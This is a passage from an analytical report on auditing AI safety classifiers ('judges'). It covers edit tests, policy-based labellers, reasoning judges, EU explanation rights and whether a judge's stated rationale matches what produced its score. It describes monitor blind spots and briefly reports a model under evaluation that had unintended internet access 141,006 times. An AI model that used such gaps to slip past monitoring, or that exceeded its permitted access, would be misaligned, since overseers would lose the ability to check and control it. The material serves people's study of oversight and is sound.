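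That is enough for a reviewer to dismiss the flags about the bride, Marek and the uncle within seconds, but the company still doesn't know what to fix. If the judge reacted to the word "shoot", it will also flag basketball coaches and people with shooting pains. If it reacted to the combination of a bride, a church and a place to stand, it will flag hardly anyone besides wedding photographers. The café prompt is worse, because the reviewer sees a real breach and confirms the flag, and the company's records then count the judge as right, whatever its reason. The café owner's account might even go to the staff who investigate election interference.

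### The argument and its premises

The difficulty can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. A judgement is sound only if it rests on features that the policy treats as harmful.
2. Many different features can lead to the same number.
3. A reviewer who sees the number and the transcript can't tell which features led to it.

If all three are true, the reviewer can't check whether the judgement is sound. They can read the transcript, form their own view and overrule the score, but that replaces the judge's assessment with their own. Even when the two agree, the reviewer can't tell whether the judge reached its score for good reasons.

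A score of 7 on one prompt doesn't show a reviewer how the judge scores other prompts, because many different scoring rules would give that prompt a 7. One judge might give high scores to requests to trace a person in hiding, and another to any message that mentions an ex. Both would give the stalking prompt a 7, but only the second would also give a high score to "How do I get my ex to sign the divorce papers?", which the judge may also have to score.

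The premise about soundness is the most disputable. People trust a thermometer, which gives no reasons, because it agrees with other thermometers. By that standard, a judge is sound if it is usually right, whatever it reacts to. The standard is reasonable for statistics about all traffic, as long as the traffic stays the same. A judge that reacts to the word "ex" could pass its tests and then fail when a firm of divorce lawyers signs up. When the decision is about one person, such as whether to close an account, it also seems right to demand that it rest on something the person did wrong, not just on a word they used.

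Many features of a prompt can lead to the same score. A scale from 0 to 10 has only eleven whole numbers, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Decimals wouldn't help, because a reviewer can't tell from a 7.3 that the judge misread a quotation. Separate scores for each category narrow the possibilities, but they expose only one of the four mistakes. If the café prompt gets a 7 for political manipulation and a 0 for fraud, the reviewer can see that the judge applied the wrong rule. The bride and Marek prompts, however, would both get a 7 for violence, one because of a word and the other because the judge misread fiction.

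A reviewer can guess that the word "shoot" was the problem, and will often be right. But reviewers guess by thinking about what might mislead a person, and a language model can go wrong in other ways. Part of the cause may also lie outside the transcript. When Zhang varied the incidental wording of a judge's own instructions, the share of responses labelled harmful changed by up to 20 percentage points. A reviewer could not detect that effect by reading the conversation. An explanation from the judge would help only if it reported what actually produced the score, which is far from certain.

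The conclusion therefore holds for a reviewer who has only a transcript and a number. Engineers who can rerun the judge are better able to audit the score.

### Three ways to audit without reasons

A company can estimate how often a given score correctly flags a breach by having people label a sample of scored conversations. If reviewers read 500 random conversations that scored 7 and find breaches in 150, then about 30% of all conversations that scored 7 contain breaches, give or take four percentage points.

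Labels can also point towards causes, if the company compares the errors with ordinary traffic. Say that 140 of the 350 harmless conversations, or 40%, involve fiction. If fiction also makes up 40% of all harmless traffic, the judge has no special problem with it. If fiction makes up only 5%, then

(0.40 / 0.05) / (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 12.7,

so harmless fiction is almost 13 times as likely to get a 7 as other harmless text. That is a strong lead, though the judge might be reacting to the violence that stories often contain and not to the fictional form. Samples also miss rare mistakes. An error that affects one 7 in 10,000 will probably not turn up among 500, even if it ruins the service for one unlucky customer.

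A second judge is much cheaper than a team of reviewers and is mainly useful for finding cases worth reading. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the evaluators disagreed on most of the harmful responses. Agreement is less informative, since judges can share a mistake. If the second judge gives the café prompt a 3, the reviewer knows that something is wrong but has no explanation for either score.

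An engineer can get the best indication of what affected the score by making one small change to the prompt, running the judge again and comparing the scores. Here are invented results for the bride prompt.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| "photograph" instead of "shoot" | 1 |
| "hotel" instead of "church" | 7 |
| "mayor" instead of "bride" | 8 |
| "with my new camera" added at the end | 1 |

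The score depends on the word "shoot", not on the church. The camera result shows that the judge takes the surrounding words into account but treats "shoot" as harmful when they leave its meaning open. The remedy is probably an instruction about ambiguous words, since a list of permitted uses of "shoot" wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

Edits that change the meaning are also useful. Removing the quotation marks and the mention of the uncle from the fourth prompt turns it into the user's own opinion, so its score should rise. If the score stays at 7, the judge is evidently ignoring who is speaking. Eiras and colleagues ran a larger edit test when they rewrote harmful responses as news and stories, which made some judges miss many more of them.

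Removing phrases from a prompt and rescoring it is an imperfect way to find out what caused a score. Scores vary between runs, so the engineer has to score each version several times to tell whether a drop from 7 to 6 came from the edit. If a prompt contains both "shoot" and "aim", and either is enough for a 7, removing one at a time leaves the score unchanged and wrongly suggests that neither matters. Testing every combination of ten phrases takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the prompt, and a conversation of forty messages has far more than ten phrases. The engineer also needs the exact judge and instructions that produced the original score.

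Together these methods are a serious answer to the argument, but they require an engineer's time and access. A reviewer with several hundred flags to clear by the end of a shift is unlikely to have either.

### Whether a precise policy is enough

Reasons may matter less when the rule is clear. If a policy forbids requests to edit a photo of a real person so that they appear undressed, a reviewer can check the label by comparing the prompt with the rule.

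In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues for judges that work from such rules. He co-founded Zentropi, which is developing a platform for this purpose, so he has a commercial interest. He argues that older classifiers learn what hate speech looks like from labelled examples, so every policy change requires new examples and retraining, which can take months. Zentropi's CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model, instead receives the policy along with the text, so changing the standards means editing a document.

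Willner's example is a labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people, which took him about an hour to make. It handles one-word commands such as "strip" and coded phrases such as "show their natural state", but is meant not to flag requests for a new image of a fictional character. He reports that it performs well on real examples from X. He had not tried it on a second dataset, where he expected it to be somewhat less accurate.

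With a rule this narrow, two reviewers will usually agree on whether the label is right, but they still can't see whether the judge applied the rule. A judge that merely reacts to the word "strip" will correctly flag the command under a photo of a woman. Reviewers won't discover the problem until the judge also flags a request to strip out the background.

Willner writes that even the most advanced general models tend to label text according to their own safety training, whatever the policy says, and that Zentropi trained CoPE to avoid this. If he is right, a general model can return the correct label without having followed the policy. An auditor could test for this by reversing a rule, so that the policy permits what it used to forbid, and checking whether the labels reverse too.

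Many harms are also hard to define with precise rules. Willner concedes that a machine may not be able to judge "this feels creepy", and limits his claim to categories where people can reasonably agree on what the policy means. The rule against tracing people who don't want to be found requires guessing what an absent person wants. A company could replace it with "no home addresses of private individuals", which is easier to check, but that rule would obstruct a solicitor with court papers to deliver and allow a stalker to ask which gym his ex goes to.

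A reviewer can check a score of 7 against the policy only if the policy explains what separates a 7 from a 6.

### When the score only orders a queue

A score used only to set the order of review needs much less justification. If reviewers open the bride prompt before the stalking prompt, the result is only a short delay, because a person will decide both cases.

The image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 is meant to work this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces it as a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the classifier examines what an image looks like, so it can find new or altered material that isn't in any database of known images. Its risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. UA.News' *OpenAI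 unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* adds that people must still review the results, and that OpenAI won't give the tool to individual developers who lack training in this kind of review.

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, describes a Google service that assigns images and videos a priority for review, with a higher priority for those more likely to be abusive. The reviewer can then see the image, and any report to the authorities is based on what it shows, so the reasons for the score hardly matter.

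News reports give two versions of OpenAI's main performance figure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The estimate comes from an evaluation on images that users had uploaded. Kumari gives the same account and attributes it to early internal evaluations. UA.News, citing The Hill, instead reports 48% fewer false flags.

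All three outlets also report that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which helps to decide between the two versions. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 400 were abusive. If total flags fall by 48%, 400 of the remaining 520 are abusive, so the share rises from 40% to 77%, a factor of 1.9. If only the 600 false flags fall by 48%, 312 of them remain, and the share rises to 56%, a factor of 1.4. A cut in total flags gives a factor of 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 whatever the starting share, but a cut in false flags gives a factor close to 2 only if nearly all the old flags were false. The version in Newsroom America and Kumari is therefore safer to use.

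Because the new tool finds roughly as many abusive images as the old one, it also misses about as many. The results from early partners are hard to compare with this. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The 72% applies only to the highest-ranked flags, where a good ranking should put most of the abuse. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier that covers how to interpret its precision, its performance across demographic groups and its known limitations.

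Sorting flags by score is harmless only if reviewers reach the end of the queue. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers have time to read 600, nobody will look at the 400 with the lowest scores. If the judge consistently scores one kind of abuse too low, those cases stay at the bottom, and reviewers who read from the top will never notice. Reading a few flags at random from the bottom each day would take little time and help catch such errors.

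### An audit of contractors' chats

Anthropic carried out a large audit of this kind in 2026, after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. About 50,000 people had produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the company's Risk Report. An internal-use marker had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there were no old scores to examine, and the audit was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts.

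The company prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff then handled them mainly based on where they came from.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
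| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92, though they identified a handful of conversations with potential for both good and bad uses.

A record of who was using the system, and for what job, resolved 95% of the flags. A sentence of explanation from the judge would have been a poor substitute, because a red-teamer and a terrorist can type the same request, and the judge could describe each request perfectly without distinguishing between them.

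But sorting by origin has its own risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that, before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person would therefore have been hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read 30 of those 378. Even if 30 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of containing none of them.

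The audit provides almost no information about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Estimating recall requires some confirmed harmful cases, and staff found none. The result is therefore consistent with no contractor having misused the models, but also with some having done so in ways that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise. The scan covered only the contractors' messages, so it also couldn't catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

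Anthropic may already have the data for a partial check. Its red-teamers were trying to elicit harmful material, so the company could calculate what share of their biology exercises the scan flagged. The lack of flags on everyone else would be fairly reassuring if the scan flagged 378 out of 400 exercises, but not if it flagged 378 out of 4,000. This check would probably overestimate recall, since a real attacker might be subtler than a red-teamer. Staff could also read some unflagged transcripts, perhaps from contractors who asked about biology without a biology assignment.

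Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees this is the right worry. He points to another lapse, in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review.

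### What affected users can demand

Users whom a judge flags have the strongest interest in a reason, but most of them never see even the number. OpenAI announced new warnings in ChatGPT together with the image classifier. Newsroom America reports that when the system flags an attempt to find abusive material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A novelist or a survivor of abuse whom the system flagged by mistake would want to know why, and might no longer have the conversation to show what they wrote.

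European Union law gives users some rights to an explanation, though none fits this case exactly. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must give a user a statement of reasons if it removes their content or suspends their account for breaking the law or its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means, the rule in question, why the content breaks it, and how to seek redress. The duty doesn't apply to a silent flag that leads to no restriction.

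It is unclear how much of an AI chat service counts as hosting. In its transparency report under the Act, Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as within scope. It lists its safety-by-design protections, which include prompt classifiers, among the protections for parts of the service that are out of scope. This is Anthropic's own interpretation, and a court might define the scope differently.

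The General Data Protection Regulation applies more broadly, because it covers personal data of any kind. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that someone needs for work could well have such an effect, but showing a banner with a helpline number would not. The company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the user has explicitly consented, but the user can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, so adding a reviewer who approves every flag may not take a decision outside Article 22.

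For decisions under Article 22, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be sufficient, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

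An edit test produces just this sort of information. The bride's photographer could understand and use a statement like "Had you written 'photograph', the score would have been 1." But a stalker could also use the equivalent statement about his own prompt, and a company would surely raise that objection.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a general right to an explanation of decisions made with AI, but its scope is narrow. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes certain uses in employment, education and credit scoring, but not ordinary moderation of a chat service. An employer that scored its workers' prompts to evaluate their behaviour might be covered, and would then have to explain the system's role and the main elements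 of the decision.

A reason for the decision is different from the judge's own rationale. A company could write to the first user in the invented examples, "We closed your account because you asked for the address of someone who had blocked you, which our terms forbid." A reviewer can write that from the transcript and the policy without knowing what the judge reacted to. That reason may fully satisfy Article 17, and the user can dispute it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling goes further with the words "actually applied", which would seem to rule out writing a respectable reason afterwards for a decision that was really based on a keyword.

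Users might also be able to get the AI judge's rationale by requesting their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, whether or not the decision was fully automated. In Nowak (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. An AI judge's written comments on a user's conversation seem similar, so the request could cover them if the company stores them. The company could object that disclosure would harm the rights of others, including its own trade secrets. If it stored only a score, such as 7, the copy would be of little use because it would not include the judge's reasons.

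## Asking the judge for reasons, and what that does to the score

A company can tell the judge to write a rationale with its score. A rationale can be one word or several paragraphs long, and its form determines how much of it a reader can check.

### Six forms of rationale

The table shows made-up examples of rationales a judge might give for scoring the painkiller question 6 out of 10. Rule 4.2, from an imaginary policy, forbids giving dangerous doses to people who may be at risk. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.

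| Form | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Self-harm | Whether the subject fits the category |
| Cited policy clause | Rule 4.2 | Whether the rule exists and covers this case |
| Quoted passage | "how many tablets would be dangerous" | Whether the user wrote those words |
| One-sentence explanation | The user asks for a dangerous dose and gives no reason. | Both claims, against the transcript |
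| Structured argument | (1) The user asks for a dangerous dose. (2) The weight suggests a real person. (3) The user mentions no emergency. (4) Rule 4.2 covers people who may be at risk. | Points 1 and 3 against the transcript and point 4 against the policy, but point 2 is a guess |
| Full chain of thought | The user wants a dose for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. A parent might ask this after an accident, but would probably mention it. A nursing student might pick a round number like this. Nothing rules out a risk to the user, so rule 4.2 may apply. Somewhere in the middle, perhaps 6. | The claims about the transcript and the policy, and which harmless explanations the judge considered |

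The quoted passage is the easiest to check, because a program can search the transcript for it and reject the output if the words aren't there. But an accurate quotation can support a bad judgement. For example, a judge could correctly quote "shoot" from the question about where to stand to shoot the bride and wrongly score the question as harmful.

Even a short rationale could have exposed some of the mistakes that readers couldn't see from a score of 7 alone. A cited clause would have shown that the judge applied the rule on fake political accounts to the café owner's reviews. A sentence such as "the user plans to dispose of a body" would have shown that the judge mistook Marek for the user. A rationale can expose such mistakes only if it states what led to the score, and a reader can't confirm that from any of the six forms.

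No reader can check a claim about what the user is thinking either, but a structured argument isolates such claims. A reviewer who sees that the score of 6 depends partly on a guess about a real person can look for evidence in the earlier messages. In a long chain of thought, the same guess is easy to miss among facts and abandoned ideas.

### Why the order matters

Like the explanation in Anthropic's self-assessment, a reason can affect the score only if the judge writes it before the score. These two output templates have the same fields in a different order.

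```
{"score": 6, "reason": "The user asks for a dangerous dose and gives no reason."}

{"reason": "The user asks for a dangerous dose and gives no reason.", "score": 6}
```

If x is the conversation, s the score and r the reason, a judge using the upper template draws the score from P(s | x) and then the reason from P(r | x, s). The reason can't affect the score, but the score makes the judge more likely to write a reason that fits it. With the lower template, the judge draws the reason from P(r | x) and then the score from P(s | x, r), so the reason can change the score.

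Reasons can improve accuracy even when the judge writes the label first, because they can help during training. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Guard 3 to give a label, then any harm categories, then a critique that justifies them. Larger models wrote the example critiques after seeing the correct labels. The training minimised the sum of the errors on the label and the critique.

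ThinkGuard's average F1 on four benchmarks was 74.8%, compared with 72.3% for the same model trained on labels alone. F1 rose from 56.0% to 63.5% on one benchmark and from 73.8% to 78.7% on another, but fell slightly on the other two. ThinkGuard writes its critique after the label, so the critique can't have improved the label at the time of use. The average gain must come from training, so a company can stop the output after the label and still keep it.

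Wen and colleagues say this order performs about as well as training a model to reason first. Their main results compare it only with label-only training, so this claim has less support than the gain over label-only training. A company can easily test the order on its own labelled conversations by swapping two fields.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

The best-documented public judge that reasons before giving a label is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, with 120 and 20 billion parameters. Developers give the model a policy and a text, and it reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers can read the reasoning and change the policy without retraining the model.

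OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with GPT-5, the two general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the safeguard versions, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the release.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
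| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The accuracy figures in the first column look poor partly because the test is strict. The model receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the model is right on all of them. With ten policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. According to OpenAI's developer guide, adding policies also lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

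These figures don't show whether reasoning helps, because all six models can reason before they answer. The rise from 32.5% to 46.3% shows that training a reasoning model for this task helps. The smaller version did as well as the larger one on both public benchmarks, which suggests that many companies could save money by using the smaller one.

OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than it, and OpenAI suggests training one when the risk is complex and accuracy matters most. The evaluation didn't include such a classifier, so the size of the gap is unknown. Second, reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on everything.

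A judge can give reasons both before and after its label. The fullest template in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the verdict, category, rule numbers and a confidence level before a short rationale, and the guide advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly". But the model has already reasoned at length in a separate channel before it writes this output. A reviewer who reads only the short rationale therefore sees a justification written after the verdict, although it may summarise the earlier reasoning. The guide also claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements.

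The chain of thought can misstate the policy, so a reviewer should use the rule numbers to look up any rule it mentions. OpenAI did not directly train the chain of thought to look a certain way, because it wanted developers to see how the model interprets a policy. OpenAI warns that the chain of thought can therefore contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model received.

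The guide's templates return 0 or 1, a category, or a confidence word such as "high". Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that makes the model end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Neither design produces a graded score, so developers who want one, for example to rank flagged conversations, have to do extra work.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies for the same model. One policy, on dangerous activities, permits the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question with "to try the challenge" added. When a judge cites a clause with examples this specific, a reviewer can quickly see whether the clause fits the prompt.

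### Does reasoning improve accuracy?

The strongest results in favour of reasoning come from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*. They had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning for about 127,000 labelled examples and trained Llama models to produce the reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one set of models on the same examples with the reasoning and another without it. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

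| Study | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, prompted | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Na | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Na | T5, 0.2 billion parameters | 80.0% | 73.0% |

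Both studies found that the small Llama model scores about 81% with reasoning, but they report different scores without it. In the GuardReasoner study, the models trained on labels alone got worse as they got larger, and the 8-billion-parameter version did better when trained on one of the four datasets (78.9%) than on all four. This suggests that the label-only training went badly, perhaps because the datasets don't all cover the same tasks. The gain from reasoning is about 4 points when measured against the 78.9% score, rather than about 16.

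Na averaged three training runs for each result. Na treats the T5 drop as weaker evidence because part of it may come from how that kind of model handles its own generated text. A much smaller model with a different, newer design, which outputs only labels, reached 82.9%. Because the design differs too, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out reasoning, and Na concludes only that a small classifier can be good enough.

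Reasoning may still help larger models or on harder cases. Na's controlled tests only covered models up to about 1.2 billion parameters, and Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. The painkiller question on its own probably gives a judge little to reason about, compared with a forty-message conversation that slowly turns into a romance scam. Neither study tested many cases like that conversation.

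Asking for reasoning hardly improved GPT-4's score, and the gain for GPT-4o is hard to interpret. GPT-4o refused to rate about 37% of the texts, and Liu, Gao and colleagues counted those refusals as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal". If asking for reasoning made GPT-4o refuse less often, its F1 could rise without its judgement improving.

For images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a judge that only outputs labels matched a reasoning judge on a benchmark of responses. It suggests that the part of the model that processes the image may limit both judges, since reasoning can't recover details that this part fails to capture.

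### How reasoning narrows the spread of scores

The judge in the earlier example put a probability of 0.45 on a score of 2 for the painkiller question and 0.55 on a score of 7 or 8, for a mean of 4.9. Suppose it must now write a reason before scoring. It scores 2 if it writes about a worried parent, and 7 or 8, with a mean of about 7.3, if it writes about a possible suicide. The token probabilities after the reason no longer show that the judge was almost evenly divided.

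The mean over many reasons is still 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 7.3 ≈ 4.9, but a single run gives a score near 2 or near 7.3. Setting the temperature to 0 makes this worse because the judge then writes the same reason nearly every time. Its scores look consistent even though it could easily have written a reason that led to the other score.

Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing when they asked judges to rate the quality of answers from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without a written explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell from 0.8 to 0.5. With the mean as the score, judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. Adding explanations lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 87.4%.

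Asking for explanations lowered accuracy mostly because it removed the information in the mean. When Wang and colleagues rated answers separately on the larger benchmark, removing the explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely digit. A company that already uses only the most likely digit would lose much less accuracy by asking for reasons.

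The results are less clear on the benchmark's safety questions, where Llama did better without explanations (80.8% against 73.0%) but GPT-4o did slightly better with them (90.3% against 89.7%). Explanations also mostly helped when judges chose the better of two answers without scoring them. These judges compared answers and did not rate prompts for harm, so the study supports the claim that reasoning narrows the spread more strongly than the claim that it makes harm scores less accurate.

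A narrow spread of scores is a particular problem when a company can tolerate very few false flags. In an invented example, two judges score 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and the reasoning judge gives every text a score of 0 or 1.

| Judge | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, threshold 0.5 | 85 | 40 |
| Without reasoning, threshold 0.9 | 70 | 10 |
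| With reasoning, any threshold | 90 | 15 |

The reasoning judge makes 25 mistakes, while the other judge makes 55 at its usual threshold. But if the company allows a false-positive rate of at most 1%, it can raise the other judge's threshold to 0.9 and still catch 70 harmful texts. No threshold would separate the reasoning judge's 15 false flags from its 90 true ones.

Real scores are less extreme, but *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found the same pattern in safety classification. Reasoning generally improved the overall ranking of texts, but judges without reasoning had better recall when the false-positive rate had to stay below 1%. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe kept rising as the judge reasoned. Keeping false positives rare despite such confident mistakes requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. Na also found that the small label-only model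 had much higher recall than a reasoning judge at a strict false-positive rate.

Strict limits on false positives are normal in live monitoring, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. A higher average F1 is therefore a weak argument for adding reasoning. The company should compare recall with and without reasoning at the false-positive rate it intends to use. It can also rank prompts for review by a score taken from the token probabilities before any reasoning, then have the judge write reasons for the reviewers.

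### A severity score with two summaries

*Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes a system at Southern California Edison, an electricity company, that checks about 10,000 customer calls a day for threats to staff and property. A language model gives each call a severity score from 0 to 100 and writes two summaries for reviewers, one neutral and one focused on threats. Analysts usually review only the calls in the top two of five severity bands.

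For a conversation with the painkiller question, the neutral summary might be "The user asked about a dangerous dose for a 60-kilogram person, and the assistant gave a limit and a poison line's number." The threat-focused summary might be "The user asked for a dangerous dose and didn't say why." Both are accurate, but a reviewer who read only the second would probably be more alarmed. Neither summary gives a reason for the score, but a large difference between them shows the reviewer where to look in the transcript.

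Presto also checks the system using other language models as judges, which don't see the original score. They first extract exact quotations that suggest a risk and assign each one a type, such as a direct or veiled threat. They then choose a severity level using only those quotations and a written rubric. Under the rubric, "you'll regret this" is low, while a threat that names a weapon or a time and place is very high.

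If the judge follows the instruction to use only the passages it quoted, those passages are the actual basis for its verdict. But quotations can lose their context. If the judge extracts "get rid of the body" but not the line that introduces Marek as a character, the verdict will be wrong, though the reviewer can find the reason. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on AI agents, judges that extracted quotations before scoring ranked the cases about as well as judges that scored the agent's action directly.

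Presto's paper describes a useful design but provides little evidence of how well it performs. It reports that a manual review of sampled calls found about 93% accuracy, but the agreement between the system and the other judges comes from simulated values. The callers were also speaking to a company's staff, and people may write quite differently to an AI assistant.

### Cost, delay and staging

Reasoning makes the judge write far more text. In the GuardReasoner study, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 17 tokens per text without reasoning and 260 with it. The average time per text rose only from 14 to 36 milliseconds, probably because the graphics processor handled many texts at once. A single user could wait much longer. At 100 tokens a second, 260 tokens take 2.6 seconds, over the two-second limit in Cloudflare's firewall.

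Na estimates that the small label-only model needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning judge. This estimate counts a full pass over the input for every token the reasoning judge writes. A model with a KV cache processes the input only once, so the difference is probably smaller in practice. Label-only judges can also rate a response repeatedly while the assistant is still writing it, which is an advantage in live use.

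At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses a staged design in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out conversations that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. Sometimes it reviews them after the user has received the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait.

Suppose a company has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A cheap judge passes 50,000 of them to a reasoning judge, including 950 of the harmful ones. At 260 tokens per conversation, the reasoning judge writes 13 million tokens, compared with 260 million if it judged all the conversations. If it recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it receives, the system catches 855 of the 1,000, an overall recall of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The reasoning judge can correct the cheap judge's false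 flags, but it never receives the 50 harmful conversations the cheap judge missed, so the cheap judge needs a low threshold for passing conversations on.

A company can also send only borderline cases to the reasoning judge. OpenAI recommends this for Osprey, an open-source rules engine, with simple rules handling the clear cases and the model interpreting the ambiguous ones. This uses reasoning where it is most likely to change a verdict. But the system acts on the clear cases without a model's rationale, and those may include the ones that lead to closed accounts.

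A judge that writes its label first, like ThinkGuard, can avoid that gap with little extra computation. It can write a critique for every conversation it flags and stop after the label for the rest. The reviewer then has a rationale for every flagged conversation, although the critique can't affect the label because the judge writes it afterwards.

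## Whether the stated reasons are what produced the score

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the score. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is whether the rationale sounds like a good reason for the score, and with correctness, which is whether its claims are true of the text. A rationale that the judge writes after the score can't have caused the score, but it might still describe what did. If the judge writes the rationale first, the rationale can affect the score and still leave out whatever led the judge to write it.

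In the invented edit test, a user asked where to stand to shoot the bride. The judge gave the question a 7 because it took "shoot" to mean firing a gun unless the user mentioned a camera. Changing the church to a hotel did not affect the score. Each of these possible rationales has only one of the three qualities.

| Rationale for the 7 | Plausible? | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has threatened this bride before. | Yes | No | No |
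| The user mentions a church. | No | Yes | No |
| "Shoot" refers to a gun unless the user mentions a camera. | No | No | Yes |

Unfaithful rationales are hardest to catch when they are plausible and correct. A judge that reacts to any mention of an ex could explain its score for the stalking prompt by writing that the user wants the new address of someone who has blocked them. That is true, and the prompt does break the policy, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect that the mention of an ex produced the score.

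Reading a rationale can't show what caused the score, so researchers change something and observe the effect. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports the objection that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The objection is fair, but inconsistency is still useful evidence, because a rationale that doesn't fit the judge's behaviour can't fully explain it.

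### Adding a detail the judge should ignore

The most direct test is to add a detail that shouldn't affect the score. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the detail caused the change, and a faithful rationale would include it. Suppose a judge is instructed to rate only the user's words. An engineer adds a line to 200 conversations saying that another filter has already flagged them, and this pushes 40 of them over the threshold. If the line appears in 3 of those 40 rationales, the stated reasons include the cause in 7.5% of the cases where it changed the result.

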